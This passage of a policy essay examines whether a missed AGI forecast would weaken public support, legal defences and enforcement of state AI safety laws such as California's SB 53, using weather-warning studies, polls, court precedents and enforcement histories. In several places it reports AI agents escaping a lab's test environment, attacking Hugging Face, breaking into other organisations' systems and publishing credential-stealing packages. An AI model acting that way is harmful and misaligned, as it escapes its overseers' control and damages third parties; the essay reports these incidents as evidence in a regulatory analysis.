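For *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed 4,162 adults in 12 southeastern US states in the summer of 2016 and matched their answers to five years of local tornado warning records. On average, almost 90% of the warnings in respondents' counties had been false alarms, and about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false. Neither the false-alarm rate nor the number of warnings predicted whether people said they had taken protective action. People who believed false alarms were common were more likely to report taking such action.

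The two studies are hard to reconcile. People may say in a survey that they took shelter when they did not, which would be a reason to trust the study of deaths more. But Lim and colleagues also found no correlation between the real local false-alarm rate and what people believed it to be. If people don't know how often warnings are wrong, it is hard to see how the real rate could make them complacent, and places with more false alarms may be more dangerous for some reason that Simmons and Sutter did not account for. Other studies of tornado warnings that Lim and colleagues reviewed also disagree with each other.

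An experiment avoids these problems because the researchers control the false alarms. In LeClerc and Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015), participants decided on each of a series of simulated nights whether to pay to salt a town's roads or risk a large penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. A computer gave them advice, and the number of false alarms varied between groups. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports 354 participants and a moderate cry-wolf effect. People made worse decisions when the false-alarm rate was very high or very low, but lowering the rate slightly did not significantly change whether they followed the advice. Adding the probability of freezing made them more likely to follow the advice and improved their decisions.

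This last result suggests that AI forecasters could protect their credibility by giving probabilities instead of naming a year. But probabilities can make a warning easy to overlook. In November 2026 the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris estimated a chance of perhaps 20% that within a year misaligned AI would prevent people from living normally, because they were dead, enslaved or caught up in the resulting disorder. Wennerberg complains that Shlegeris buried this extraordinary claim in dry qualifications.

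#### How far does the comparison with weather go?

Someone in Alabama may hear several false tornado warnings in a year, whereas a forecast of AGI by the end of 2027 can fail only once. If people still take shelter when almost nine in ten local warnings are false, a single missed date seems unlikely to destroy their trust. People also have to act immediately on a tornado warning, while a law stays in force without any action by the public.

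Other differences make the AI case look worse. Tornadoes keep striking, which reminds people that the danger is real, but nobody has yet seen AGI or a catastrophe caused by it. AI companies and their allies would also have the money and motive to remind voters of a missed date, whereas no industry gains from persuading people to ignore tornado warnings. The missed date could join a list of failed AI predictions going back to the 1950s. The weather studies are therefore good evidence that one false alarm need not make people complacent, but poor evidence about how people react when somebody campaigns on that false alarm.

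### Experiments with AI dates and warnings

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran an experiment with 2,440 American adults to test whether the date of an AI forecast matters (summarised in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, 2025). One group read no forecast, and the other three read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers in many occupations by 2026, 2030 or 2060.

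Reading any of the forecasts made people somewhat more concerned about unemployment, but the earlier dates generally did not make them more worried about losing jobs than the later ones. None of the forecasts changed support for policies such as a universal basic income, limits on automation or retraining. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 date significantly increased worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found that date more credible than an imminent one.

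If predicting a near date for AGI adds no support for a policy, there is no added support to lose when the date passes without AGI. A missed date could still make people distrust the forecasters, which the experiment did not test. Menon and Zhang also asked about unemployment policies rather than safety plans or incident reports, and they ran the survey in March 2024, when AI was much less capable. With four equal groups of about 610 people, the experiment had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 standard deviations between any two groups. That difference is small, but an even smaller one could matter in a close vote.

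Warnings of extinction affect people's concern about AI. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI destroying humanity, headlines about its present harms, headlines about its benefits, or no headlines. In two of the experiments, the extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale. Participants still worried more about immediate harms such as misinformation and job losses.

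In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans a packet of articles about the dangers of AI, including a warning that the clock was "ticking". The participants' views of AI shifted substantially in a single sitting. The questions included some on the loss of human control and the value of safety testing, but none on support for regulation.

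A public event at Harvard in March 2026 had a larger effect on a less typical audience. The event was about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book which argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment among 89 attendees rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. The attendees had chosen to come, and there was no comparison group. Still, if newcomers can change their minds this much in an evening, a well-publicised missed forecast might change them back.

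#### From concern to support for a law

A failed forecast would probably reduce support for AI laws mainly by making AI seem less dangerous. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of hypothetical regulations. People chose a regulation 12 percentage points more often if it put safety ahead of innovation. This preference was strongest among those who considered AI risky or unpredictable, and it did not differ between the political left and right.

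A loss of concern about AI might reduce support for regulation only slightly, as an invented example shows. Suppose 60% of voters think AI is very risky, and 80% of those voters support a disclosure law, compared with 60% of everyone else. Total support is 72%. If a failed forecast leads 10% of all voters to stop thinking AI is very risky, and they then support the law at the same rate as other unworried voters, total support falls to 70%.

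The failure of Anthropic's forecast could also lead some voters to want stricter regulation, if it made them trust AI companies less. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed a national American survey from 2023. People who saw more risk in AI or trusted the government more were more likely to support slowing AI development or banning some systems, while people who trusted AI companies were less likely to. These are correlations, though, and losing trust in a company may not change someone's views about the law.

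None of these studies told people that an AGI forecast had failed and then asked whether they still supported an AI law.

### Polls, the autumn of 2026 and the midterms

American voters disliked AI and wanted regulation before the warnings of autumn 2026. In June 2026, a Council on Foreign Relations article reported that 26% felt positive about AI and 46% felt negative. The same month, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that likely voters preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative offered. Majorities in both parties preferred them to deregulation, and 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a poll from that autumn, found that three-quarters of adults wanted strong regulation.

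The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and people often support a safety rule in a poll that doesn't mention its drawbacks. But Americans still chose safety when Lundgren and Tallberg made them choose between safety and innovation.

These polls also provide a weak test of how a missed date affects support for AI laws. Sacks declared the "doomer narratives" wrong in August 2025, and the *AI 2027* forecasters postponed their dates that autumn. Newsom still signed SB 53 in September 2025, and Illinois legislators passed SB 315 almost unanimously the following year. This suggests that postponed forecasts don't quickly destroy support for AI laws, but few voters had probably heard of the postponement. The two polls can't measure any change in support either, because they asked different questions of different groups.

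Officials are more likely than voters to know what the forecasters said. Vice President JD Vance had mentioned *AI 2027*, and Krishnan took the postponement of its forecast date personally. Lundgren and Tallberg found that well-educated, high-earning professionals and managers put less weight on safety than other people. A missed date could therefore reduce support for regulation among the people who write and enforce laws without changing public opinion much.

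Public attention to AI risk surged in September 2026 after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). Coxon had warned that AI might be out of control by the end of 2027, but people were also worried about recent events. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) argued for aggressive regulation, citing that summer's disclosures that AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken into other organisations' systems. If 2027 ends with AI still under control, only the concern that came from Coxon's warning is likely to fade.

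The midterm elections in November, which Democrats won by wide margins, gave opponents of AI regulation little encouragement. Transformer, an AI policy publication, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that the AI industry's campaign groups had done poorly and pro-safety groups well, but that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Those measures mostly concerned data centres. CNBC counted 41 data-centre measures in ten states, and voters sided against data centres in almost all of them (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, November 2026). Opponents of the data centres complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, none of which depends on a forecast of AGI.

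Voters' other worries about AI are similarly concrete. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about risks to jobs and children mobilised people most, while the risk of extinction was the least effective message in every demographic group. A missed AGI date would not ease most of these worries. This only partly helps SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois, because those laws deal with catastrophes. Voters who care mainly about jobs and children may want new laws on those subjects and not notice if a legislature weakens the laws on catastrophes.

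Party loyalty could also change how people interpret 2027 ending without AGI. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) began their experiment in the United States, Germany and Italy from the observation that AI had not yet become a strongly polarising issue. In September, however, President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax". If Republicans come to agree with him and Democrats don't, a missed date may mostly confirm what each side already believes.

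Pollsters could test this by asking the same people about a law such as SB 53 before and after a forecast AGI date. If the forecast fails, they could remind a random half of the respondents of that before asking again. Comparing the two halves would show the effect of the reminder separately from the effects of other events that year. Pollsters could first try this in July 2027, when Redwood's test for Anthropic's forecast is due.

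## Can a court strike down a law because its forecast failed?

A court probably could not strike down California's SB 53, or the similar laws in New York and Illinois, merely because AGI had not arrived. American judges can strike down a law only if it breaks a higher rule, usually one in the Constitution, and not just because the legislature's reasons turned out to be wrong. A failed forecast helps a challenger only if that higher rule makes the law's validity depend on facts. For a disclosure law, the rule most likely to do so is the protection of free speech. The AI company xAI has already challenged two other state AI laws on free speech grounds, though neither suit is reported to rely on a failed forecast.

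### What findings do in court

Since findings impose no duties, a company can't escape SB 53 just by proving one of them wrong. Findings mainly help judges see what problem the legislature had in mind and what public interest the law serves.

Judges don't have to accept a legislature's findings. In *United States v. Morrison* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down part of the Violence Against Women Act, although Congress had made extensive findings about how gender-motivated violence affected the national economy. A legislature also doesn't have to make findings. Illinois's SB 315 has none, and that alone is not a ground for challenging it.

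### When the facts behind a law change

The leading cases began with a housing shortage in Washington, where the First World War had brought many government workers. In October 1919 Congress let tenants stay after their leases ended, at the old rent unless a new Rent Commission changed it. Congress declared that wartime conditions were endangering public health and hindering the government, and it limited the law to two years. In *Block v. Hirsh*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1921, a landlord named Hirsh wanted the cellar and first floor of his building back from Block, a tenant whose lease had run out.

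The Court upheld the law five to four. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a legislature's statement of facts does not bind the courts, but that a statement about public conditions deserves "great respect". He added that everybody knew about the housing shortage. The two-year limit also helped, since Holmes thought a temporary measure could be valid where a permanent one would not be. The dissenters replied that the country had been through other wars without relaxing the Constitution.

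Congress extended the law twice. The second time, on 22 May 1922, it declared that the emergency still existed and added two years. That August the Rent Commission cut the rents at the Chastleton, an apartment house. New owners bought the building soon afterwards and sued, arguing that the emergency was over. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chastleton Corp. v. Sinclair* (1924), Holmes wrote that Congress's declaration, so far as it concerned the future, was "no more than prophecy" and that later events could prove it wrong. He also wrote that a law that depends on an emergency "may cease to operate if the emergency ceases or the facts change".

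Holmes noted that the government now needed fewer workers and that builders might have eased the shortage. He said that if the only question had been whether the law was still in force in 1924, the Court would have had to answer no. But the case was about rents in 1922, so the Court sent it back to a lower court to determine what conditions were like then.

*Chastleton* is the best precedent for an opponent of an AI law whose forecast has failed. Holmes treated rent control as constitutional because of the emergency, so the end of the emergency removed the law's legal basis. But the precedent is of limited use because courts no longer require an emergency for ordinary business regulation. The California Supreme Court held in *Birkenfeld v. City of Berkeley* (1976) that a city could control rents without one. California doesn't need an emergency to make a company publish a safety plan either.

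The Supreme Court repeated the changed-facts rule in *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938) but made it much harder to use. Congress had banned interstate shipments of filled milk, which is skimmed milk with another fat added in place of the cream, and had declared in the statute that it harmed health and deceived buyers. The Court upheld the ban in a case against a company charged with shipping filled milk, and told judges to presume that facts exist to support a business regulation, whether or not the legislature has stated any. A challenger could still try to prove that the facts behind a law no longer existed. The same company, by then called Milnot, did so 34 years later, in 1972, when a federal judge in Illinois barred officials from applying the ban to its product because very similar imitation dairy foods were legally on sale.

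*Shelby County v. Holder* (2013) is the most famous modern case of this kind. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 required some states and counties, mostly in the South, to get federal approval before changing their election rules. Congress chose places that had used devices such as literacy tests and had low voter registration or turnout in 1964, and it later added data from 1968 and 1972. In 2006 it renewed the requirement for 25 years without changing this formula. By then the gap between white and black registration in Alabama, where Shelby County is, had fallen from about 50 percentage points to less than one.

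The Court struck down the formula by five votes to four, because Congress was imposing a present burden based on decades-old facts. Congress had collected thousands of pages of evidence of recent discrimination, but it had not used this evidence to decide which places to cover. The approval requirement stayed in the statute but applied to almost nobody.

An AI developer would find *Shelby County* hard to use against a state because the Court relied on the principle that Congress needs a strong reason to treat states differently, and companies have no similar right to equal treatment. The closer parallel to that case in SB 53 would be an outdated computing threshold, not an outdated forecast of AGI. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* predicts that more efficient methods will produce models that are more capable than today's best but need fewer than the threshold's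 10^26 operations. If California left the threshold unchanged, SB 53 could cover the wrong models. The law's yearly review of its definitions should make this less likely, although the legislature would have to act on the recommendations.

### How much deference do predictions get?

Courts judge most business regulation by rational-basis review, under which a law stands if a legislature could reasonably have believed that it would serve a legitimate purpose. Judges may supply that purpose themselves. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Supreme Court said that legislators could rely on rational speculation unsupported by evidence.

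Minnesota banned throwaway plastic milk containers but allowed cardboard ones, expecting this to help the environment. A trial judge heard the evidence and found that the ban would not achieve its aims. In *Minnesota v. Clover Leaf Creamery* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld the ban anyway, because legislators could reasonably have believed that it would work.

Under this test, a missed AGI date would hardly matter. Some of the best-known forecasters still took the 2027 date seriously in late 2026. A legislator who relied on their forecast might turn out to be wrong, but it would be hard to call the belief irrational.

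The *Turner Broadcasting* cases applied a stricter test to a prediction about television. In 1992 Congress required cable companies to carry local broadcast stations because it expected many stations to decline or fail if cable companies dropped them. The cable companies objected that choosing channels was a form of speech. In 1994 the Supreme Court said that judges should defer substantially to Congress's predictions but must check that it had drawn reasonable inferences from substantial evidence. It sent the case back for more evidence, which took about 18 months to gather. In 1997 the Court upheld the law 5–4. It asked whether Congress's conclusion had been reasonable on the evidence before it, and did not require proof that Congress had been right.

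In 2030 a state would cite *Turner* to argue that its forecast had been reasonable when legislators voted, while a developer would cite *Chastleton* to argue that the law had since lost its basis. The two decisions are compatible, because a forecast can be reasonable when a legislature relies on it and still be a poor reason to keep the law after the forecast fails. States also can't be sure of receiving the deference Congress received in *Turner*, because the Court deferred partly out of respect for Congress as an equal branch of the federal government.

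### Why free-speech review is stricter

Judges examine the facts more closely when a law restricts a constitutional right. In 2003 Congress banned a method of abortion used mainly in the second trimester, finding that it was never medically necessary and that no medical school taught it. In *Gonzales v. Carhart* (2007), the Supreme Court said that judges have their own duty to check such findings. It pointed out that some medical schools did teach the method and that doctors disagreed about whether it was ever medically necessary.

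The Court upheld the ban by five votes to four despite the demonstrably false finding, because legislatures may act when medical opinion is divided. The Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, but courts' duty to check facts comes from much older cases and applies to other rights too.

A law that makes a company publish something regulates its speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three levels of review for such laws:

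- Under strict scrutiny, the default for laws that dictate what someone must say, the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws pass.
- Under intermediate scrutiny, which covers commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and restrict speech no more than necessary.
- Under the most lenient test, named after the 1985 case *Zauderer*, the state may require purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures that are reasonably related to its interest and not unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws pass.

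The result therefore depends heavily on how judges classify the speech. *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a California law that made large social media companies report twice a year on how they moderated hate speech, misinformation and similar material. A trial judge applied *Zauderer* and let the law stand. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that the reports were not commercial speech because they had to address politically divisive subjects. It applied strict scrutiny and blocked the reporting rules. But Sokhansanj and Arnold note that the judges suggested a state could still require companies to disclose their existing policies.

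Scientific disagreement can also make a disclosure controversial. Courts have struck down, because scientists disputed the risk, required warnings that acrylamide (a chemical that forms in some cooked foods) and the weedkiller glyphosate may cause cancer. The Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that required online services to report on the dangers their products posed to children. Under that law, companies had to give opinions on what was harmful.

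The Ninth Circuit's decision of 9 November 2026 on two California climate laws matters even more for AI. One law requires companies with over $1 billion in revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and the other requires companies with over $500 million to report their financial risks from climate change. *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (Stempel, 2026) describes the laws as the first of their kind. The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups had sued to stop them.

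A divided court held that California could probably make companies report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, because these are facts that investors can use. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the court accepted studies which found that such mandatory reporting had cut emissions by about 7–8%. But the majority thought that California probably could not make companies report their suppliers' and customers' emissions, which the reporting companies often have to estimate.

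The requirement to file climate-risk reports also did badly in court. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that companies would have had to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to judge how climate change should affect their strategy. The majority thought this forced companies to give subjective opinions on a politically contested subject. These were preliminary rulings on who was likely to win, and either side could seek further review, but they suggest that a state's disclosure law is more likely to survive if it asks companies to report what they have done rather than what they think will happen.

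### The lawsuits so far

No company appears to have sued over SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315 by early December 2026. The lawsuit that could affect these laws most is xAI's challenge to AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of publicly available generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect.

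xAI argues that AB 2013 compels it to speak, is too vague, and takes away the value of its trade secrets without compensation. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* (2026) reports that it asked the court to apply strict scrutiny. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. He decided that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help customers compare AI models, and applied intermediate scrutiny. He also warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning once the court had more evidence.

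xAI quoted a legislative analysis to try to show that the law was really aimed at bias in AI. Bernal replied that the quoted words came from a supporter's testimony, and that nothing similar appeared in the statute or in any legislator's statements. If other judges follow this reasoning, forecasts made only in speeches or testimony, such as a campaigner's claim that AGI would arrive by 2027, should do little to weaken the defense of a law that never mentions AGI.

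xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has appealed to the Ninth Circuit. California's attorney general told the court in July that the law regulates "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for the company could endanger SB 53, SB 315 and the RAISE Act too. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports California in the case, told the publication that the company's chance of winning was probably "pretty low". Even a narrow loss for the company could leave intermediate scrutiny in place, which would make later suits easier to bring.

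On 9 April 2026 xAI also sued to block a Colorado law on AI used in decisions about jobs, housing, education, health care and financial services. The law was then due to take effect on 30 June. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* lists six constitutional claims, mainly about free speech and equal protection, and reports that xAI called developing an AI model an "expressive act". According to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*, xAI also argued that Colorado was regulating work done entirely in other states, since the company is headquartered in California and has no offices in Colorado.

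### A challenge to SB 53 in 2030

Suppose AGI has not arrived by 2030 and a large developer asks a federal court to block SB 53's disclosure requirements. Its lawyers argue that the legislature acted out of fear of powerful AI and that the fear proved unfounded.

The developer would almost certainly lose under rational-basis review, because the legislature could reasonably have believed that safety plans and incident reports would help the state prevent or respond to disasters. Finding (j), the legislature's statement of concern about catastrophic risks, would not be false just because AGI had not arrived. It would give the judge a stated purpose for the law, but the law would survive without it.

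The developer would have a much better case on free speech grounds, though not against every duty. The table compares the main duties in AGORA's copy of SB 53 with the nearest rulings. The last column is an estimate because no court has ruled on SB 53.

| What SB 53 requires | Nearest Ninth Circuit ruling | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about each new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses | Companies' own emissions, which California may probably make them report | The state wins |
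| The company's safety framework | *X Corp.*, where the judges suggested that a state could require disclosure of existing policies | The state probably wins |
| Incident reports | None very close, but the reports are mostly factual | The state probably wins |
| Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Reports on climate risk and on harm to children, both blocked | Uncertain |

California could reasonably defend the risk summaries. A developer sets its own thresholds and summarises assessments it has already carried out, so it would be reporting what it tested and found. By contrast, climate-risk reports required companies to guess what governments and courts would do. But assessing whether a model might help somebody kill more than 50 people still involves a prediction, and a judge could easily see the result as an opinion on a disputed question.

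Finding (j) matters most at this stage because the court can use it to identify the public interest that the disclosures serve. But under *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993), a Supreme Court case about accountants who wanted to phone potential clients, a state that regulates commercial speech must prove that the harm it fears is real. A finding that "there is concern" doesn't prove this. California would need evidence from outside the statute, such as the expert report in finding (o) and what AI systems had done since.

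Some evidence of harm from AI agents already exists. In May 2026, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. In June, an Australian government health portal was breached. In July, according to LawAI, about 1,200 AI agents were involved in the escape from OpenAI's test environment, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. This evidence would still be relevant if AGI came late, though a judge in 2030 would also want to know whether such incidents were still happening.

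The developer could use the same incidents against the state. LawAI points out that SB 53 requires developers to report most kinds of incident only after somebody has been hurt or a catastrophic risk has materialised, so they often won't have to report an AI agent that escapes and attacks another company. If the law misses the incidents its defenders cite, the state will find it harder to argue that the law directly advances its purpose. A California executive order has asked officials to recommend a broader definition of an incident. LawAI wants one based on observable events, such as an autonomous cyberattack, instead of a developer's view of whether catastrophic risk has increased. That change should also help California in a free-speech case, because developers would be reporting facts.

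A missed AGI date could still weaken the state's case indirectly. If the miss helped make AI catastrophe a partisan issue, the developer could argue more convincingly that the risk summaries forced it to take sides. Judges might then apply strict scrutiny to a duty they would have considered factual in 2026.

Even if a developer won its challenge, the court might not strike down the whole law. Under a 2025 Ninth Circuit ruling on social media feeds, a challenger seeking to block an entire law on free-speech grounds must show in detail how the law affects each kind of company it covers. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice's Attack on California's Addictive Feed Regulation* quotes the court as saying this will often be "nearly impossible". If the court blocked only the risk summaries, it would have to decide whether the other duties could remain in force without them.

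California could also order precautions directly instead of requiring companies to write about risk. In the climate case, the majority suggested that the state could regulate the emissions themselves. A law that required developers to secure their model weights might survive a free-speech challenge more easily than one that required them to assess the risk of theft, even though securing the weights would burden them more. This would change if courts accepted xAI's argument that building a model is itself expression.

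The developer's last argument would be that SB 53 burdens interstate commerce. Under the Supreme Court's usual test, a state law that treats local and outside companies alike is valid unless its burden on commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. Finding (j) would help California describe those benefits, but the state probably would not need to rely on it much. SB 53 does not favour Californian companies, and several leading developers are based in the state. In 2023 the Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, even though nearly all the affected farmers were in other states.

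### If the only finding were a date

Suppose another state had enacted the same duties in 2026 with a single finding: "Artificial general intelligence will arrive by the end of 2027." By 2030 that statement would be plainly false under most definitions of AGI.

The law would still pass rational-basis review. The state could argue the forecast was reasonable in 2026, and the judge could uphold the duties for another reason, such as the danger of cyberattacks. The interstate-commerce challenge would probably fail too, because judges can consider benefits that the legislature did not list.

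The free-speech case would be harder to defend than California's. The state's lawyers could point to committee reports and testimony to show that legislators had also worried about weapons and hacking. If the record contained only predictions of AGI, they would have to offer a new reason after the developer sued. Under intermediate or strict scrutiny, judges won't supply a better reason for the state, and they may distrust one that its lawyers seem to have invented for the trial. The duties to publish basic facts might survive as a way to inform customers. The risk summaries would be in serious danger of being struck down, and the false finding would increase that danger.

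The legislature could reduce this danger by replacing the finding before anybody sued. The new finding could list recent AI incidents and explain why the state still needed reports about them. But judges would check whether the new finding was true. Congress renewed its declaration of a housing emergency in 1922, and the U.S. Supreme Court still let the Chastleton's owners try to prove that no emergency existed.

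## Could AI safety laws stay on the books and go unenforced?

An AI safety law could survive every court challenge and still do little if officials stopped applying it. That could happen whether or not AGI arrives by the end of 2027. New York City barely enforced its law on automated hiring tools for two years, and President Trump declined to enforce the law on TikTok's sale for about a year, though neither law rested on a forecast that had failed. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and no company appears to have paid a penalty under it so far. But in November the state's attorney general sued OpenAI over an attack by its AI agents on another company, so the state's officials are not ignoring AI safety.

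### How public attention rises and fades

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs argued that Americans' interest in most domestic problems follows an "issue-attention cycle". A long extract from his article, in the blog post *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), sets out five stages:

1. Before the public notices, a bad situation exists and may already alarm some experts.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, and people believe that the government can solve the problem quickly.
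3. People gradually realise that a solution would cost a great deal and require sacrifices from those who benefit from the way things are.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged, avoid the subject or get bored, and another problem usually takes its place.
5. The problem gets little attention apart from occasional revivals, but the agencies and programmes created in the second stage usually remain.

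Downs's account does not involve failed predictions. If interest in AI risk has fallen by 2028, a missed AGI date may have sped up the decline, but Downs would have expected interest to fall anyway.

He thought the cycle mainly affects problems that hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and are no longer exciting. AI safety fits the second condition well, since AI companies and many of their customers gain from fast development. It fits the condition about hurting a minority less well, because a catastrophe could hurt everybody, although AI incidents have harmed few people so far.

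Downs wrote that the new institutions "almost always persist". His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which President Lyndon Johnson had set up to fight poverty and which still existed in 1972. It was a poor example, because President Nixon began dismantling the office the next year and Congress abolished its successor in 1981. However, several of the office's programmes survived in other departments. One was Head Start, which provides preschool education to poor children.

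*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested the idea on 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In the areas where the years before and after the peak could be compared, activity averaged 66% higher afterwards. The government also tended to replace organisations rather than close them. In commerce, for example, replacements rose from 38% of all changes in the 1930s to 76% in the 1940s.

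The 66% figure is rough. Changes in transportation rose only from about 20 per decade before the peak to 22 in the one decade after it. Peters and Hogwood also counted abolitions as activity, and they did not measure whether the surviving organisations enforced anything. Their results suggest that New York's new AI office is more likely to be merged into another organisation than to disappear, but an office can survive for years without fining a company.

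Support for a policy can also last longer than attention to it. A review of a decade of polls, published in the environmental research institute magazine Resources, found that few people still listed pollution among the country's biggest problems, but support for protecting the environment had lasted.

Some issues escape the cycle. In *Why Do Issues “Whose Time Has Come” Stick Around?*, Goss and Lacombe studied about 4,500 letters sent to newspapers over 40 years and found that gun control had become a lasting public concern, entirely because supporters of regulation had begun to write more often. They attribute this to repeated threats, such as mass shootings and attempts to loosen gun laws, combined with growing hostility between the political parties.

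In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, Ziosi (2026) expects AI incidents to become more frequent and more serious. Downs's theory implies that people will get used to them, whereas the history of gun control suggests that each incident could bring more people into the argument. Incidents are more likely to draw people in if they have identifiable victims and if the parties take opposite sides. But party conflict would also give one party a reason to repeal or neglect the laws when it won power.

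### How enforcement fails

Officials can fail to enforce a law for several reasons:

- The agency has too little money or too few staff to check on anyone.
- The staff can't detect violations, often because the companies hold the evidence or decide for themselves whether the law covers them.
- One official has the sole power to bring cases and chooses not to.
- The executive openly announces that it will not apply the law.

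#### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 suffered mainly from the first two problems. Since July 2023, the law has required employers that screen job applicants with certain automated tools to commission a yearly audit for race and sex bias, publish the results and notify applicants.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Each employer largely decides whether its software counts as a covered tool, so an outsider can't tell whether one that posted nothing broke the law, had no such tool, or had concluded that its tool was exempt.

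The city's consumer protection agency relied on complaints and received two in the first two years. Applicants seldom know that software has rejected them, so they have little reason to complain. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the state comptroller's auditors concluded in December 2025 that enforcement was "ineffective". RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the auditors examined 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, compared with the one the agency had found.

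If all 17 were real violations, the agency detected about 6% of them. With a $500 fine for a first violation, the expected fine would be about $30, although the law treats each day of use as a separate violation.

The comptroller's audit at least exposed the neglect. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the agency agreed to adopt most of the recommendations. Employers were already using the tools when the city passed Local Law 144, so laws justified by existing capabilities can evidently go unenforced too.

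#### The TikTok law

In the TikTok case, the government openly refused to enforce a law. Congress passed the law in April 2024 with large majorities from both parties. It required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business by 19 January 2025. After that date, app stores and hosting companies that continued to serve the app could owe $5,000 per user, a theoretical maximum of $850 billion for TikTok's roughly 170 million American users. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously two days before the deadline.

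President Trump took office the day after the deadline and ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. He then extended the pause four times. The law allowed one extension of up to 90 days, and only if the president certified that a sale was well advanced. ByteDance completed a deal on 22 January 2026, a year and three days late, and kept just under 20% of the new company.

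The law still had some effect that year. Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their American app stores until mid-February 2025, when the attorney general assured them in writing that they would not be penalised. The threat of enforcement also gave ByteDance a reason to keep negotiating. Almost nobody could make the government enforce the law, because American courts seldom order the executive to bring a case.

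Disclosure laws can also go unenforced. In March 2025 the Treasury announced that it would not fine American companies for failing to report their owners under the Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress had passed four years earlier. Later that month it exempted them from the reporting requirement.

A president can't order a state attorney general to stop enforcing SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315. But the states' own officials could neglect these laws, and voters might not notice.

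### SB 53's first year

Only California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can seek civil penalties under SB 53. The maximum is $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning about that much every five minutes, so bad publicity and the cost of a lawsuit are probably stronger deterrents than the fine.

Developers send incident reports and risk summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services, which describes the filings as confidential on its web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. CalMatters (2025) reported that the public can't obtain incident reports through records requests. Legislators and the governor can see them, though passages may be removed to protect trade secrets. Journalists and campaigners therefore have no direct way to check whether a company has reported what it should.

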